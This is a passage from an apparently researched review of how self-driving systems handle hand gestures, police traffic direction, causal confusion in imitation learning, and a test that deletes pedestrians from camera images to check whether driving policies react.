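The paper gives no chance level. Random guessing among nine labels would be right 11 per cent of the time, but that is too low a baseline. The model Qwen2 answered "Stop" for 56 of the 62 snippets and was right in a third of cases, so a program that always answered "Stop" would probably have done about as well. The best model, VideoLLaMA3, was right in 52 per cent of cases but confused "Reverse" with "Stop". One of the licensed drivers also described part of the "Reverse" clip as a signal to stop or slow down. At 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, much less than a driver at a junction would normally see. The drivers who wrote the descriptions had the advantage of knowing the whole video and its title.

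Real pedestrians gesture less clearly than an actor. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a public collection of 346 short dashcam videos, only 23 of which contained an explicit gesture towards the car. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a pedestrian was signalling to the vehicle in each of these 23 videos and in 46 others without such a gesture. It could answer yes, no or unsure. It missed the gesture or was unsure in 21 of the 23 videos that had one. Most of the gestures in those 21 were small and quick, such as a hand raised at waist height while holding a shopping bag. One was a nod that the researcher could not find even after watching the video repeatedly.

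GPT-4o was also wrong or unsure in 26 of the 46 videos without a gesture, often because somebody was looking at the car or walking in front of it. It gave the correct definite answer for 22 of all 69 videos, whereas always answering "no" would have been right for 46. This comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, since "unsure" is sometimes a sensible answer, and Tran and colleagues wanted to find the causes of errors, not to rank models. But always answering "no" would miss every gesture, so neither approach would be useful at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

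*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests separately whether a model can identify a gesture and whether it can choose the right response. It combines 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, two of them on roads. The model must name the gesture and then choose one of five responses: stop at once, pay more attention, get help, do nothing, or check because the evidence is insufficient. The right response depends on the scenario. For example, an open palm from a person in a lane of moving traffic calls for an immediate stop, but the same gesture at a crossing where the vehicle has already stopped calls only for more attention.

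GPT-4o named 98.4 per cent of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3 per cent of the time. When it was given the correct name and a description of the hand's shape instead of the photograph, it still chose correctly only 56.2 per cent of the time. Errors in recognising the gestures were therefore not the main problem. A rule that did not use the photograph and gave the most common right answer for each scenario scored 58.3 per cent.

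| Test | Task | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bossen and colleagues | Name one of nine gestures | 52% | 11% by guessing, perhaps 33% by always answering "Stop" |
| Tran and colleagues | Decide whether a pedestrian is signalling to the car | 32% | 67% by always answering "no" |
| Kim and colleagues | Name one of six gestures | 98.4% | 17% by guessing |
| Kim and colleagues | Choose one of five responses | 53.3% | 20% by guessing, 58.3% from the scenario alone |

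The gap between naming and responding is large, but the comparison with the rule that uses no images is less certain. The benchmark contains only 48 separate combinations of gesture and scenario, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o's score runs from about 40 to 66 per cent. GPT-4o scored 52.6 against the rule's 37.3 on an F1 score that gives all five responses equal weight. The right answers are also debatable, because Kim and colleagues settled them in discussion with three other academics and did not test whether ordinary people would agree.

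These tests are weak evidence about the best current models. The GPT-4o version in the benchmark dates from August 2024, and Tran's team ran their test in January 2025. None of the models was controlling a car. The method still applies to newer systems, though, and a high score for naming gestures should not count as evidence that a system can respond to them correctly.

### Whom to obey

A driver at a junction has to work out whom a gesture is meant for before acting on it. An officer may raise one palm to stop traffic on one road while using the other hand to wave traffic through from another. Bossen and colleagues filmed two such combined gestures, but their classification test counted only the part addressed to the camera. A self-driving car in real traffic has to identify which part is addressed to it from the direction of the officer's body, face and arm.

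The car also needs to judge whether the person has the authority to give the order. A police officer, unlike a passer-by, can send traffic through a red light. But authority matters less when the order is to stop. If a man in ordinary clothes runs into the road waving both arms, a sensible driver stops without asking who he is, because there may be a fallen cable around the corner. A car should require much better evidence before obeying "go" than "stop", because a mistaken start can cause a crash, while a mistaken stop usually just causes a delay.

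In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan adds that the car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, or that an officer may send it towards a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Officers also don't always use hand gestures to exercise authority, and Hogan gives the example of highway patrol cars that a Waymo car tried to pass on a California freeway in November 2026.

A genuine order from an officer to go permits the driver to enter the junction, but it doesn't guarantee that the road is clear. The driver still has to look, because the officer may not have seen a cyclist approaching behind a bus.

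An end-to-end policy may not learn all this from recordings. Bossen and colleagues point out that if an officer waves cars forward while the traffic light is green, a network may not learn which of the two caused the driver to move. The two signals rarely conflict in ordinary driving, so recordings contain few examples that would separate them.

### Cars that meet police officers

The most detailed public account of a driverless car obeying an officer's hand comes from a crash. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles because, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports, they had "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". (A recall can be a software update, as it was here.)

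AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash, based on the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

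Waymo concluded that its software did not fully retain a traffic director's command while that person was hidden, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo said this was the only collision it had linked to the fault. The company finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

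If Waymo's account is right, the car recognised the gesture and identified it as directed at itself, but did not apply the rule that an order to stop stays in force until the officer cancels it. An attentive human driver keeps waiting even when the officer is hidden from view. To do the same, the car may have to remember the order for much longer than it would need to remember a headlight flash, because the officer can stay hidden for some time.

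The car's movements alone wouldn't prove even that much. A car that ignored the officer, stopped for crossing traffic and set off when the road looked clear could have moved in much the same way. Waymo can check its records to see what the software detected, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

A second incident has a similar weakness as evidence. On 20 November 2026, police in Phoenix were closing off a crash scene when an officer strung tape in front of a stopped Waymo car. According to Waymo's account in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the tape fell to the ground and the car inched forward, then stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled for it to stop. FOX 10 describes the car as driving through the tape and getting stuck. An officer then contacted Waymo's support staff, and the car backed out and left by another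 route. The car's stop doesn't show that it understood the officer's signal, because a self-driving car should stop for anybody standing directly in front of it.

Gestures were even less effective in San Antonio in April 2026. Futurism's *Police Officer Helplessly Waves Arms at Waymo* describes a video of an officer waving at a Waymo car that had entered a restaurant's drive-through lane from the wrong end. Police said officers followed the procedure for getting into the car and that it "was manually moved". The video does not show why the waving failed. The car may not have recognised the gesture, or it may have recognised it but found no safe way to comply.

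### Managing by motion alone

Someone could reply that gestures hardly matter, because a car can handle most encounters by responding to how others move. Good evidence supports this. Drivers in Braunschweig negotiated mainly through movement, pedestrians seem to do the same, and the drivers in virtual reality were more relaxed with a car that only adjusted its speed to theirs. In the incident with the family at the kerb, responding to their first step would have avoided the danger.

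Relying on motion fails when movement gives no clue or is misleading. Suppose an officer beside a junction raises a palm towards a self-driving car because an ambulance is approaching behind a building. The light is green, the road ahead is empty, and nothing in view is moving. A car that relies on motion would drive into the junction. If the officer instead waved it through a red light to clear the way, the car would stay where it was and block the ambulance.

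The crash on 8 May was similar to the first of these situations. After the cross-traffic had passed, the car's only reason to keep waiting was the officer's earlier gesture, which was no longer in view.

A company could program its cars to stop and ask for remote assistance at any junction where someone is directing traffic. That could be a reasonable safety measure, since staff can look at the camera images and tell the car what the officer wants, but the staff would then be interpreting the gestures, not the driving system. The car would still have to notice that someone is directing traffic, and wait for an answer while an officer urges it to move.

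A closed-loop test could show how much a car understands of a traffic officer's hand signals. Testers would keep the lights and the other traffic the same and change only how the officer appears to the car. They could turn the officer to face another road, replace the uniform with ordinary clothes, or park a lorry in front of the officer for ten seconds after the signal to stop. A competent car should stay where it is while the lorry hides the officer, even if the road looks clear. The testers would also need to run the lorry scene without an officer, because a car that waits just as long there is not responding to the officer's signal.

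## Imitation learners that copy the wrong cue

A car trained by behaviour cloning may wait at a junction for the wrong reason, because the training does little to favour the right one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cars. The network in one car receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other car's network is identical, but the dashboard is blacked out in its images. Both reproduce the recorded driving well. On the road, the second network still drives well, but the first brakes only when the indicator is already on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

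### A light that predicts braking

Drivers usually brake for a second or more at a time, so the indicator is an excellent guide to whether they will still be braking a moment later. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The driver brakes and the light comes on. A moment later the pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking. With each arrow pointing from a cause to its effect, the causal graph is:

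$$\text{light}_t\leftarrow\text{action}_{t-1}\leftarrow\text{pedestrian}_{t-1}\rightarrow\text{pedestrian}_t\rightarrow\text{action}_t$$

The light and the action at time $t$ are correlated because the same pedestrian causes both, and the causal graph has no arrow from the light to the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) likewise treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the expert's braking and the light turning on.

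In the recordings, braking is much more likely when the light is on. But if an experimenter switched the light on by hand, the driver would take no notice:

$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})>P(\text{brake}),\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=P(\text{brake})$$

The $do$ marks an intervention, in which somebody sets a value from outside instead of observing it. Once a cloned policy drives, its own actions set the light. If it fails to brake at first, the light stays off, and the policy keeps going because the light is off.

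De Haan and colleagues tested the idea without building the two cars. They used two simulated control tasks, one of them a one-legged hopping robot, and three Atari games. In each case they trained two identical networks and gave one of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this was a number on the screen. Both networks made almost no errors when predicting the expert's actions in play they had not trained on. But the network with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored worse than the other network even though its prediction error was lower.

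Dequan Wang and colleagues ran a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But the policy with past positions did worse when it drove, averaging 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9 interventions against 1.3. These results are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it, because they varied widely and don't show which input misled the policy.

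### Finding the cause by intervening

Better statistical analysis of the same recordings may not identify which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the expert's action. The two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the irrelevant previous action shared 0.65. When the researchers took the preceding moment into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause.

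To correct this, they test guesses about which inputs the expert used. They first train one network on a random selection of its inputs at each step, hiding the rest, so that it learns a policy for each of the $2^n$ possible selections of $n$ inputs. Then they let the network drive with one selection at a time and record the total reward. They fit a linear model to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and use the estimates to favor promising selections in later trials. Alternatively, they find the situations in which the policies' actions differ most and ask the expert what to do there.

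Running the policies worked better than asking the expert. Running them revealed the true causes within tens of trials on MountainCar and the hopping robot, and asking the expert also helped on those two control tasks. On the games, asking the expert didn't help, but running the policies matched a network that had never seen the misleading number on Pong and one of the other games.

De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only in simple simulated settings and left realistic ones to later work. Driving on a street is much harder than playing Pong. The researchers compressed each Pong image into 30 numbers, and the method depends on causes and distractions being represented by different numbers. When they deliberately mixed the inputs on MountainCar, the results got worse. The trials also require running policies that may be confused, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road.

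### Cars that stay stopped

The car's own speed can mislead a policy in the same way as the dashboard light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes policies cloned from an expert program that drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, because waiting at a red light takes up far more frames than pulling away. The cloned policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some stopped and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

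They found that the problem got worse with more training data. The table compares how policies trained on 10 hours and 100 hours of driving performed on roads with no other traffic.

| Test conditions | Reached the goal, 10 h | Reached the goal, 100 h | Ran out of time, 10 h | Ran out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
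| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

More data hurt performance strikingly in the last row but helped in the row above it. The 10-hour policy also did better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was, which is hard to explain. Separate trainings on the same data could produce very different drivers. In one pair that differed only in its random starting point, one policy tended to run into other cars and the other stopped a lot for no reason. A firmer finding, from a separate count, is that the share of cars that had stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out rose with the amount of data.

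All the recordings came from one simulated town, so ten times as much driving added less than ten times as much variety. Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that the policies reacted better to car models and colours that were common in the training data, whereas a driver who understood what a car is would react equally well to unfamiliar ones.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version of this problem. A policy that sees several recent frames can infer the expert's last action and repeat it. The researchers studied this in six simulated robots by measuring how well a program could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. For the hopping robot, the prediction error for the clone, the policy trained to imitate the expert, was one-eighth of the error for the expert, so the clone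 repeated itself far more. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

### A worked example at a red light

An example with invented numbers shows how a copying policy can score so well. A human driver waits at a red light for 20 seconds, sets off when it turns green and drives for another 20 seconds. A policy chooses between "stop" and "go" ten times a second, so it makes 400 decisions. In a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, it uses the traffic light and chooses correctly. In the rest, it repeats the previous action.

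On the recording, the previous action is the human's. Repeating it is right every time except at the moment when the human sets off, so the expected accuracy is

$$1-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{400}$$

When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so after the light turns green, the car stays stopped until the policy next uses the light. This takes $1/\varepsilon$ decisions on average, so the average delay is $(1/\varepsilon-1)/10$ seconds.

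| Decisions that use the traffic light | Accuracy on the recording | Average delay after green |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.750% | Never sets off |
| 1% | 99.753% | 9.9 seconds |
| 10% | 99.775% | 0.9 seconds |
| All | 100% | None |

When a policy is tested on a recording, an error from copying the previous action lasts only a tenth of a second, because the human driver sets off anyway and the next frame shows the correct action. When the policy drives the car itself, nobody corrects the error, so it can continue. Testing on a million such recordings instead of one would not change the percentages.

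Ranking driving policies by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. A policy that always uses the traffic light but misreads it in 2 per cent of frames would score only 98 per cent. It would jerk forward a few times while waiting at a red light, but it would set off almost as soon as the light turned green.

### Steering towards the next point on the route

Some shortcuts make a policy drive better, at least for a while. Many policies in CARLA receive their route as target points, positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023), a policy with target points completed 84 per cent of its route on average and never strayed far from it. The same design with instructions such as "turn right" instead completed 56 per cent and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

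The recorded expert always drove through the target points, so the network learned to steer straight at the nearest one. When the researchers pushed the car out of its lane, it headed for the next point and returned to the lane centre. This hid the trouble behaviour cloning usually has with small steering errors. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner into the oncoming lane. In one of these scenes, the network's internal map of the road was fairly accurate, but the part that planned the path seems to have made little use of it.

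Jaeger and colleagues also found that what looks like caution can come from averaging. Their expert program drove at one of four target speeds between 0 and 29 km/h, but the cloned policy also used the speeds in between. When its predictions were uncertain, such as when a green light might change or a cyclist might cut in, it chose an intermediate speed, which often helped it stop in time. A version that always chose the most likely of the four speeds raised collisions with vehicles from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 0.83. A passenger who felt the car slow down near a cyclist could easily credit it with more understanding than such averaging requires.

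### Good scores without cameras

The nuScenes result described earlier, in which a planner without cameras matched two leading camera systems, involves the same mistake. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) described a predecessor of that planner. The predecessor's input was just 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its planned path was 0.29 metres from the human's on average, compared with 0.37 for the camera system VAD. Its collision rate was slightly worse, at 0.19 per cent against 0.14, but the difference was only two or three cases out of 4,819.

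Some of these inputs contained part of the answer. The researchers set the command to "left" if the recording showed the car moving more than two metres left in the next three seconds. The recent positions came from a human driver who could see the road, so Li and colleagues left them out. They also tested the camera systems with and without data on the car's own motion.

| Planner | Uses cameras | Uses the car's own motion | Average distance from the human path | Paths that cross the road edge |
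|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without cameras | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| Keeps current speed and direction | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

Without the car's own motion as an input, both camera systems did worse on distance than a rule that always continues straight ahead. Much of nuScenes is straight driving, where the current speed is almost enough to plan the path. But the recorded motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the falling speed gives the planner a cue to keep braking, just as the dashboard light did. VAD depended so heavily on this input that it planned absurd paths when the researchers set the speed to 100 metres a second.

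The cameras still helped somewhat, since UniAD's paths crossed the road edge less often than those of the planner without cameras, even when UniAD had no data on the car's own motion. This advantage barely shows up in the distance measure.

Zhai and colleagues call their planner an "impractical toy", and it had a success rate of 1 per cent in closed-loop tests on *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds real traffic scenes in simulation. It also had the largest open-loop error there, because the recordings contained more varied driving than nuScenes. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) had already argued that the problem is the choice of test data and measures, not open-loop testing itself. That is a fair defence against the nuScenes result, but it doesn't help with a shortcut like the one at the red light, where the human's next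 action hides each error.

### What the remedies remove

One remedy is to add disturbed driving to the training data so that the policy learns how to recover. Jaeger and colleagues shifted and rotated the camera at random and adjusted the correct path to match. This change and a new network component that preserved more of the road's layout together cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre. But disturbing the steering only teaches a policy to correct its steering. Codevilla and colleagues added steering noise when they collected their data, and their cars still got stuck.

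A seemingly more direct fix is to hide the misleading input. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving policy, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. But a policy may also need that input. Without the car's speed, it can't determine whether to brake for a bend. Hiding the speed may not work either, because a policy that receives several frames can estimate it from them. When Wen and colleagues randomly dropped past observations, five of their six robots did worse than with plain behavior cloning.

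Wen and colleagues' own method is more selective, because it lets the policy keep whatever information the expert's previous action shares with the correct next one. They train a second network to guess the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to make that guess fail. The method raised a walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, though the expert's reward was 2,428. For the hopping robot, one version increased the error on recorded data tenfold but still more than doubled the reward. The researchers had to know in advance which cue to remove, and they report no significant improvement yet with images as input.

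Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This pushes the network to pick up visual cues for how fast to drive, such as free space or a traffic light. On empty roads in the new town and weather, success rose from 66 to 90 per cent, though some cars still got stuck.

Closed-loop training addresses the cause of the inertia and copycat problems. In a method called DAgger, the policy acts, and an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. A car stuck at a green light then becomes a training example with the answer "go". With 1,000 such answers, Wen's walking robot scored 2,170, close to the expert's score, but the hopping robot in de Haan and colleagues' tests needed tens of thousands of answers. On a real road, the method could also expose people to the dangerous situations that a half-trained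 policy creates. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid further questions to the expert by varying a system's starting state and using the results to decide which inputs to hide. They demonstrated this on a balancing pole and a simulated arm.

Reinforcement learning goes further, because the reward need not depend on what the human did. A car that never leaves the traffic light gets no reward for progress, even if it predicts the recordings well. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* cites RAD, which trains a driving policy this way in scenes reconstructed from camera images. But a reward learned from people's preferences can also depend on the wrong cues. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which this happened on three robot tasks, even after many preference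 comparisons.

Closed-loop training helps stop a policy from relying wrongly on the brake light, the speed and the last action because the policy's own behaviour changes these cues. It helps much less when a ball always appears near parked cars, because the two appear together whether or not the policy brakes, even in an accurate simulator. The same is true when an officer waves traffic on while the light is green. To separate such cues, developers have to change the scene itself, as a 2026 test does by editing a pedestrian out of camera images.

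### Current policies and larger datasets

Research from 2025 and 2026 still treats the fault as unsolved. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, write that current end-to-end planners exploit biases in their data as shortcuts. They add a module to the network based on a standard formula from causal inference:

$$P(A\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(A\mid X,c)\,P(c)$$

Here $X$ is the policy's input, $A$ is the action and $c$ is the driving context. If $X$ is a ball, the formula finds the right action for a ball in each kind of street, then averages the results, weighting each kind of street by how common it is overall rather than by how often balls appear there. The module approximates the contexts with a learned dictionary of typical cases. Tang and colleagues report that the module makes planning more robust to biased data and to noise designed to cause confusion. But the formula can correct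 only for contexts that the dictionary captures, and the network has to learn those from recordings too.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also calls shortcut learning an open challenge, and adds that the gains from language models may partly come from new shortcuts through text. The sharp drop in performance on Fail2Drive, the benchmark of altered scenes, fits this view, although a policy can fail in unfamiliar scenes for other reasons.

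This evidence does not show whether the much larger datasets of companies such as Tesla have reduced the problem. The controlled experiments are small, and their results differ. Codevilla's team found that the inertia problem worsened as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours. Jaeger's team tripled its training data by repeating the same routes with different traffic, and the overall driving score in unfamiliar towns rose from 54 to 60, but the team did not measure the shortcuts separately.

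More data probably helps where it contradicts a shortcut. Recordings from many cities will include balls on wide, empty roads and parked cars without balls. More data should help much less when a system learns to repeat the previous action, because drivers everywhere spend far more time continuing what they are doing than changing it. Ashok Elluswamy's warning about spurious correlations suggests that Tesla, which has one of the largest collections of driving data, doesn't expect more data alone to solve the problem either.

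A company could use the measure from Wen's team to check its cars for copying. It would compare how well the last few actions predict the next one when the policy drives and when attentive people drive the same roads. A policy that simply drives more smoothly than people would also look repetitive, so the comparison should focus on moments when something changes, such as a light turning green.

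## Removing a pedestrian from the camera image

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deleted a pedestrian from real camera frames and compared the plans that six publicly released driving policies produced with and without the pedestrian. For each policy, the plan typically changed very little.

### Three versions of one frame

Each test started from a frame that a real car recorded with a pedestrian in or near its path. The researchers made two altered copies. In one, they removed the pedestrian and used a program to fill the gap with matching background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian but made the image look roughly like night by darkening it, dulling the colours, and adding a blue tint and some noise. Each policy planned a path from each of the three versions, while its other inputs, such as the car's speed, stayed the same.

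LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are end-to-end policies that produce no text. SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 are VLA models, but the researchers examined only their trajectories. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, and the other five learned from recordings of real roads. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses a laser scanner, so the researchers deleted the pedestrian from its laser data too.

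To check the edits, they ran a separate object detector on every version. It detected the pedestrian in all the original frames, in 89.9 per cent of the darkened ones and in 8.5 per cent of those with the pedestrian removed.

### When a change of plan counts as avoidance

The comparison covers the first 2.5 seconds of each plan, with a position every tenth of a second, or 26 positions in all. Let $X^O_t$ be the car's planned position at time $t$ with the original frame, $X^R_t$ the position with the pedestrian removed and $X^N_t$ the position with the night-style frame. Yang and colleagues define two displacements:

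$$F=\frac{1}{26}\sum_{t}\lVert X^{O}_t-X^{R}_t\rVert,\qquad I=\frac{1}{26}\sum_{t}\lVert X^{O}_t-X^{N}_t\rVert$$

$F$ is the average distance, in metres, that removing the pedestrian moves the plan. $I$ is the same average for relighting the image, which they think should not change the correct plan.

A large $F$ doesn't show that the plan moved away from the pedestrian. For that they use clearance, the distance between car and pedestrian minus 1.4 metres for half the car's width and the person's body. They measure it to wherever the pedestrian went in the recording and average it over the plan, counting anything above 10 metres as 10. $\Delta S$ is the average clearance with the pedestrian visible minus the average with the pedestrian removed. A response counts as avoidance if

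$$F\ge 0.5\text{ m},\qquad \Delta S\ge 0.5\text{ m},\qquad F>I$$

The third condition applies only where a night-style plan exists.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 4 metres a second and a man is standing in its lane 10 metres ahead. When the man is deleted from the image, the policy plans to keep the car at the same speed, which would bring it to his position after 2.5 seconds. When he is visible, the policy plans to brake at 1.2 metres per second squared, and the plan ends with the car 3.75 metres short of him. The two plans are on average about 1.3 metres apart, so $F=1.3$. Because he is straight ahead, each metre less that the car travels adds a metre of clearance, so $\Delta S$ is also 1.3. In the darkened frame, the policy brakes slightly less, at 1.0 metres per second squared, which gives $I=0.2$. The response meets all three conditions.

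If the policy had braked just as much with the man deleted, $F$ would be zero, however safe the plan.

### How the six policies responded

The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore in the NAVSIM benchmark, all with a pedestrian near the car's path. Testing six policies on each scene gave 1,476 cases, of which 35 met all three conditions. That count is hard to interpret by itself because most of the recorded cars were standing still, and a plan to remain stopped is usually correct for a stationary car.

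The researchers therefore ran every scene again with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 metres a second, which brought the total to 4,428 cases. They kept only the 787 in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the person. In 15 of these, or 1.9 per cent, the response counted as avoidance. The third condition was not applied at the two imposed speeds because there were no night-style plans for them, but it could only have lowered the count. For every policy, including the pedestrian in the image changed the median planned distance by at most 0.08 metres and the median clearance by at most 0.03 metres.

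On a separate set of nuScenes frames, they calculated what they call hazard sensitivity:

$$HS=\tfrac14\left[\Delta A+\Delta C+\Delta T+\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta S}{1\text{ m}}\right)\right]$$

Each $\Delta$ again compares the plan made with the pedestrian visible to the plan made with the pedestrian removed. $A$ is 1 if the car never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. $C$ is the smallest clearance between them, capped at one metre, and $T$ is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the car first comes within a metre of the pedestrian. The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means seeing the pedestrian made the plan no safer.

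| Policy | Planned distance compared with the human driver's | Hazard sensitivity | Plans at 8 m/s that hit the pedestrian, visible | Plans at 8 m/s that hit the pedestrian, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
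| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The recorded human drivers scored 0.57 on hazard sensitivity, but this is only a rough reference because it compares the human's path with a policy's plan, and the two differ for many reasons. For example, a driver waiting at a red light keeps clear of a pedestrian without having to notice one. Still, the policies scored close to zero. The last two columns show why a collision count alone would be misleading. DiffusionDrive seldom hits anyone because it plans to cover only half the distance a human would. AutoVLA drives about as far as a human and hits the pedestrian in roughly three out of ten plans, whether or not the pedestrian is visible.

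The plans that did move showed no consistent direction overall. Of 121 such cases in the NAVSIM scenes, clearance rose in 43 and fell in 42. SimLingo accounts for many of these, moving closer in 32 cases and further away in 13. If both counts cover the same cases, the other five policies moved away 30 times and closer only 10 times. DiffusionDrive rarely reacted, but when it did, clearance rose by a median of 2.16 metres. So some policies have a weak tendency to move away from the pedestrian, which is not visible in the combined count.

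Darkening the nuScenes frames changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. A change of plan isn't necessarily wrong, since a careful driver might well slow down at night. But in the darkened frames DiffusionDrive planned to go 37 per cent faster, SimLingo 16 per cent and LTF 12 per cent, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian as a result.

### From Boston to Singapore

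Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore. Yang and colleagues registered seven predictions based on 88 nuScenes frames from Boston before analysing 148 frames from Singapore. The table gives the results for five policies; the sixth, Alpamayo 1.5, replaced an older version after they had registered the predictions.

| Prediction | Result in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Relighting moves every plan more than removing the pedestrian | Held |
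| The policies keep their order by planned distance | Held (rank correlation 0.90) |
| They keep their order by how steady the plan is when the pedestrian requires no reaction | Held (0.60, the minimum required) |
| SimLingo hits the pedestrian most often, whether or not the pedestrian is visible | Held |
| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15 for every policy, even at the upper end of its confidence interval | Failed for two policies, with upper ends of 0.18 and 0.20 |
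| More than 70 per cent of individual scores stay within their Boston confidence intervals | Failed (60 per cent) |
| A technical prediction about the directions in which plans move | Failed (the opposite happened) |

Hazard sensitivity remained low, with every policy below 0.12 in both cities. The prediction failed because 148 frames were too few to rule out a somewhat higher value. The agreement on steadiness could be due to chance, since five policies in random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.60 with the Boston order about one time in six.

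### What could explain so little avoidance

The plans cover only 2.5 seconds, but this is enough to show most reactions. Braking at just 0.5 metres per second squared from the start would give an $F$ of about 0.5 metres. The test could miss a plan to wait 1.5 seconds and then brake hard, since braking at 5 metres per second squared from that point gives an $F$ of only about 0.4 metres. But in all 787 cases the car would come within a metre of the pedestrian before the 2.5 seconds ended, so waiting that long to brake would be dangerously late.

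In some of these cases, the car did not need to avoid the pedestrian. Passing 90 centimetres from somebody on a pavement is often normal on a narrow street, and a person who stepped out in front of a stationary car might have stayed on the kerb if the car had been moving at 8 metres a second. These objections are weaker for the collision rates, which count only plans that would hit the person. On the nuScenes frames, removing the pedestrian from the image changed those rates by at most 3.9 percentage points.

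Averaging the clearance creates a problem that Yang and colleagues do not list among their limits. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres a second towards a woman standing 10 metres ahead. If the policy doesn't detect her, the planned path hits her after 1.25 seconds and ends 10 metres beyond her, with an average distance from her of 5.2 metres. If the policy detects her, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops 3.6 metres short, the average distance is 5.0 metres. $\Delta S$ is slightly negative, so a correct emergency stop doesn't count as avoidance.

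Fifteen may therefore be an undercount. But a stop like this would shorten the plan by 13.6 metres, and the median plan changed by centimetres. The collision rates and three of the four parts of hazard sensitivity don't use average clearance, and they also show very little response.

The most serious difficulty is the imposed speeds, which were used in 734 of the 787 cases. The other 53 cases used the recorded speeds and included one avoidance. That rate is also 1.9 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. The imposed speeds can also contradict the images. AutoVLA receives four successive frames from each camera, and if the recorded car was stationary, these frames show no forward motion even when the speed input is 8 metres a second.

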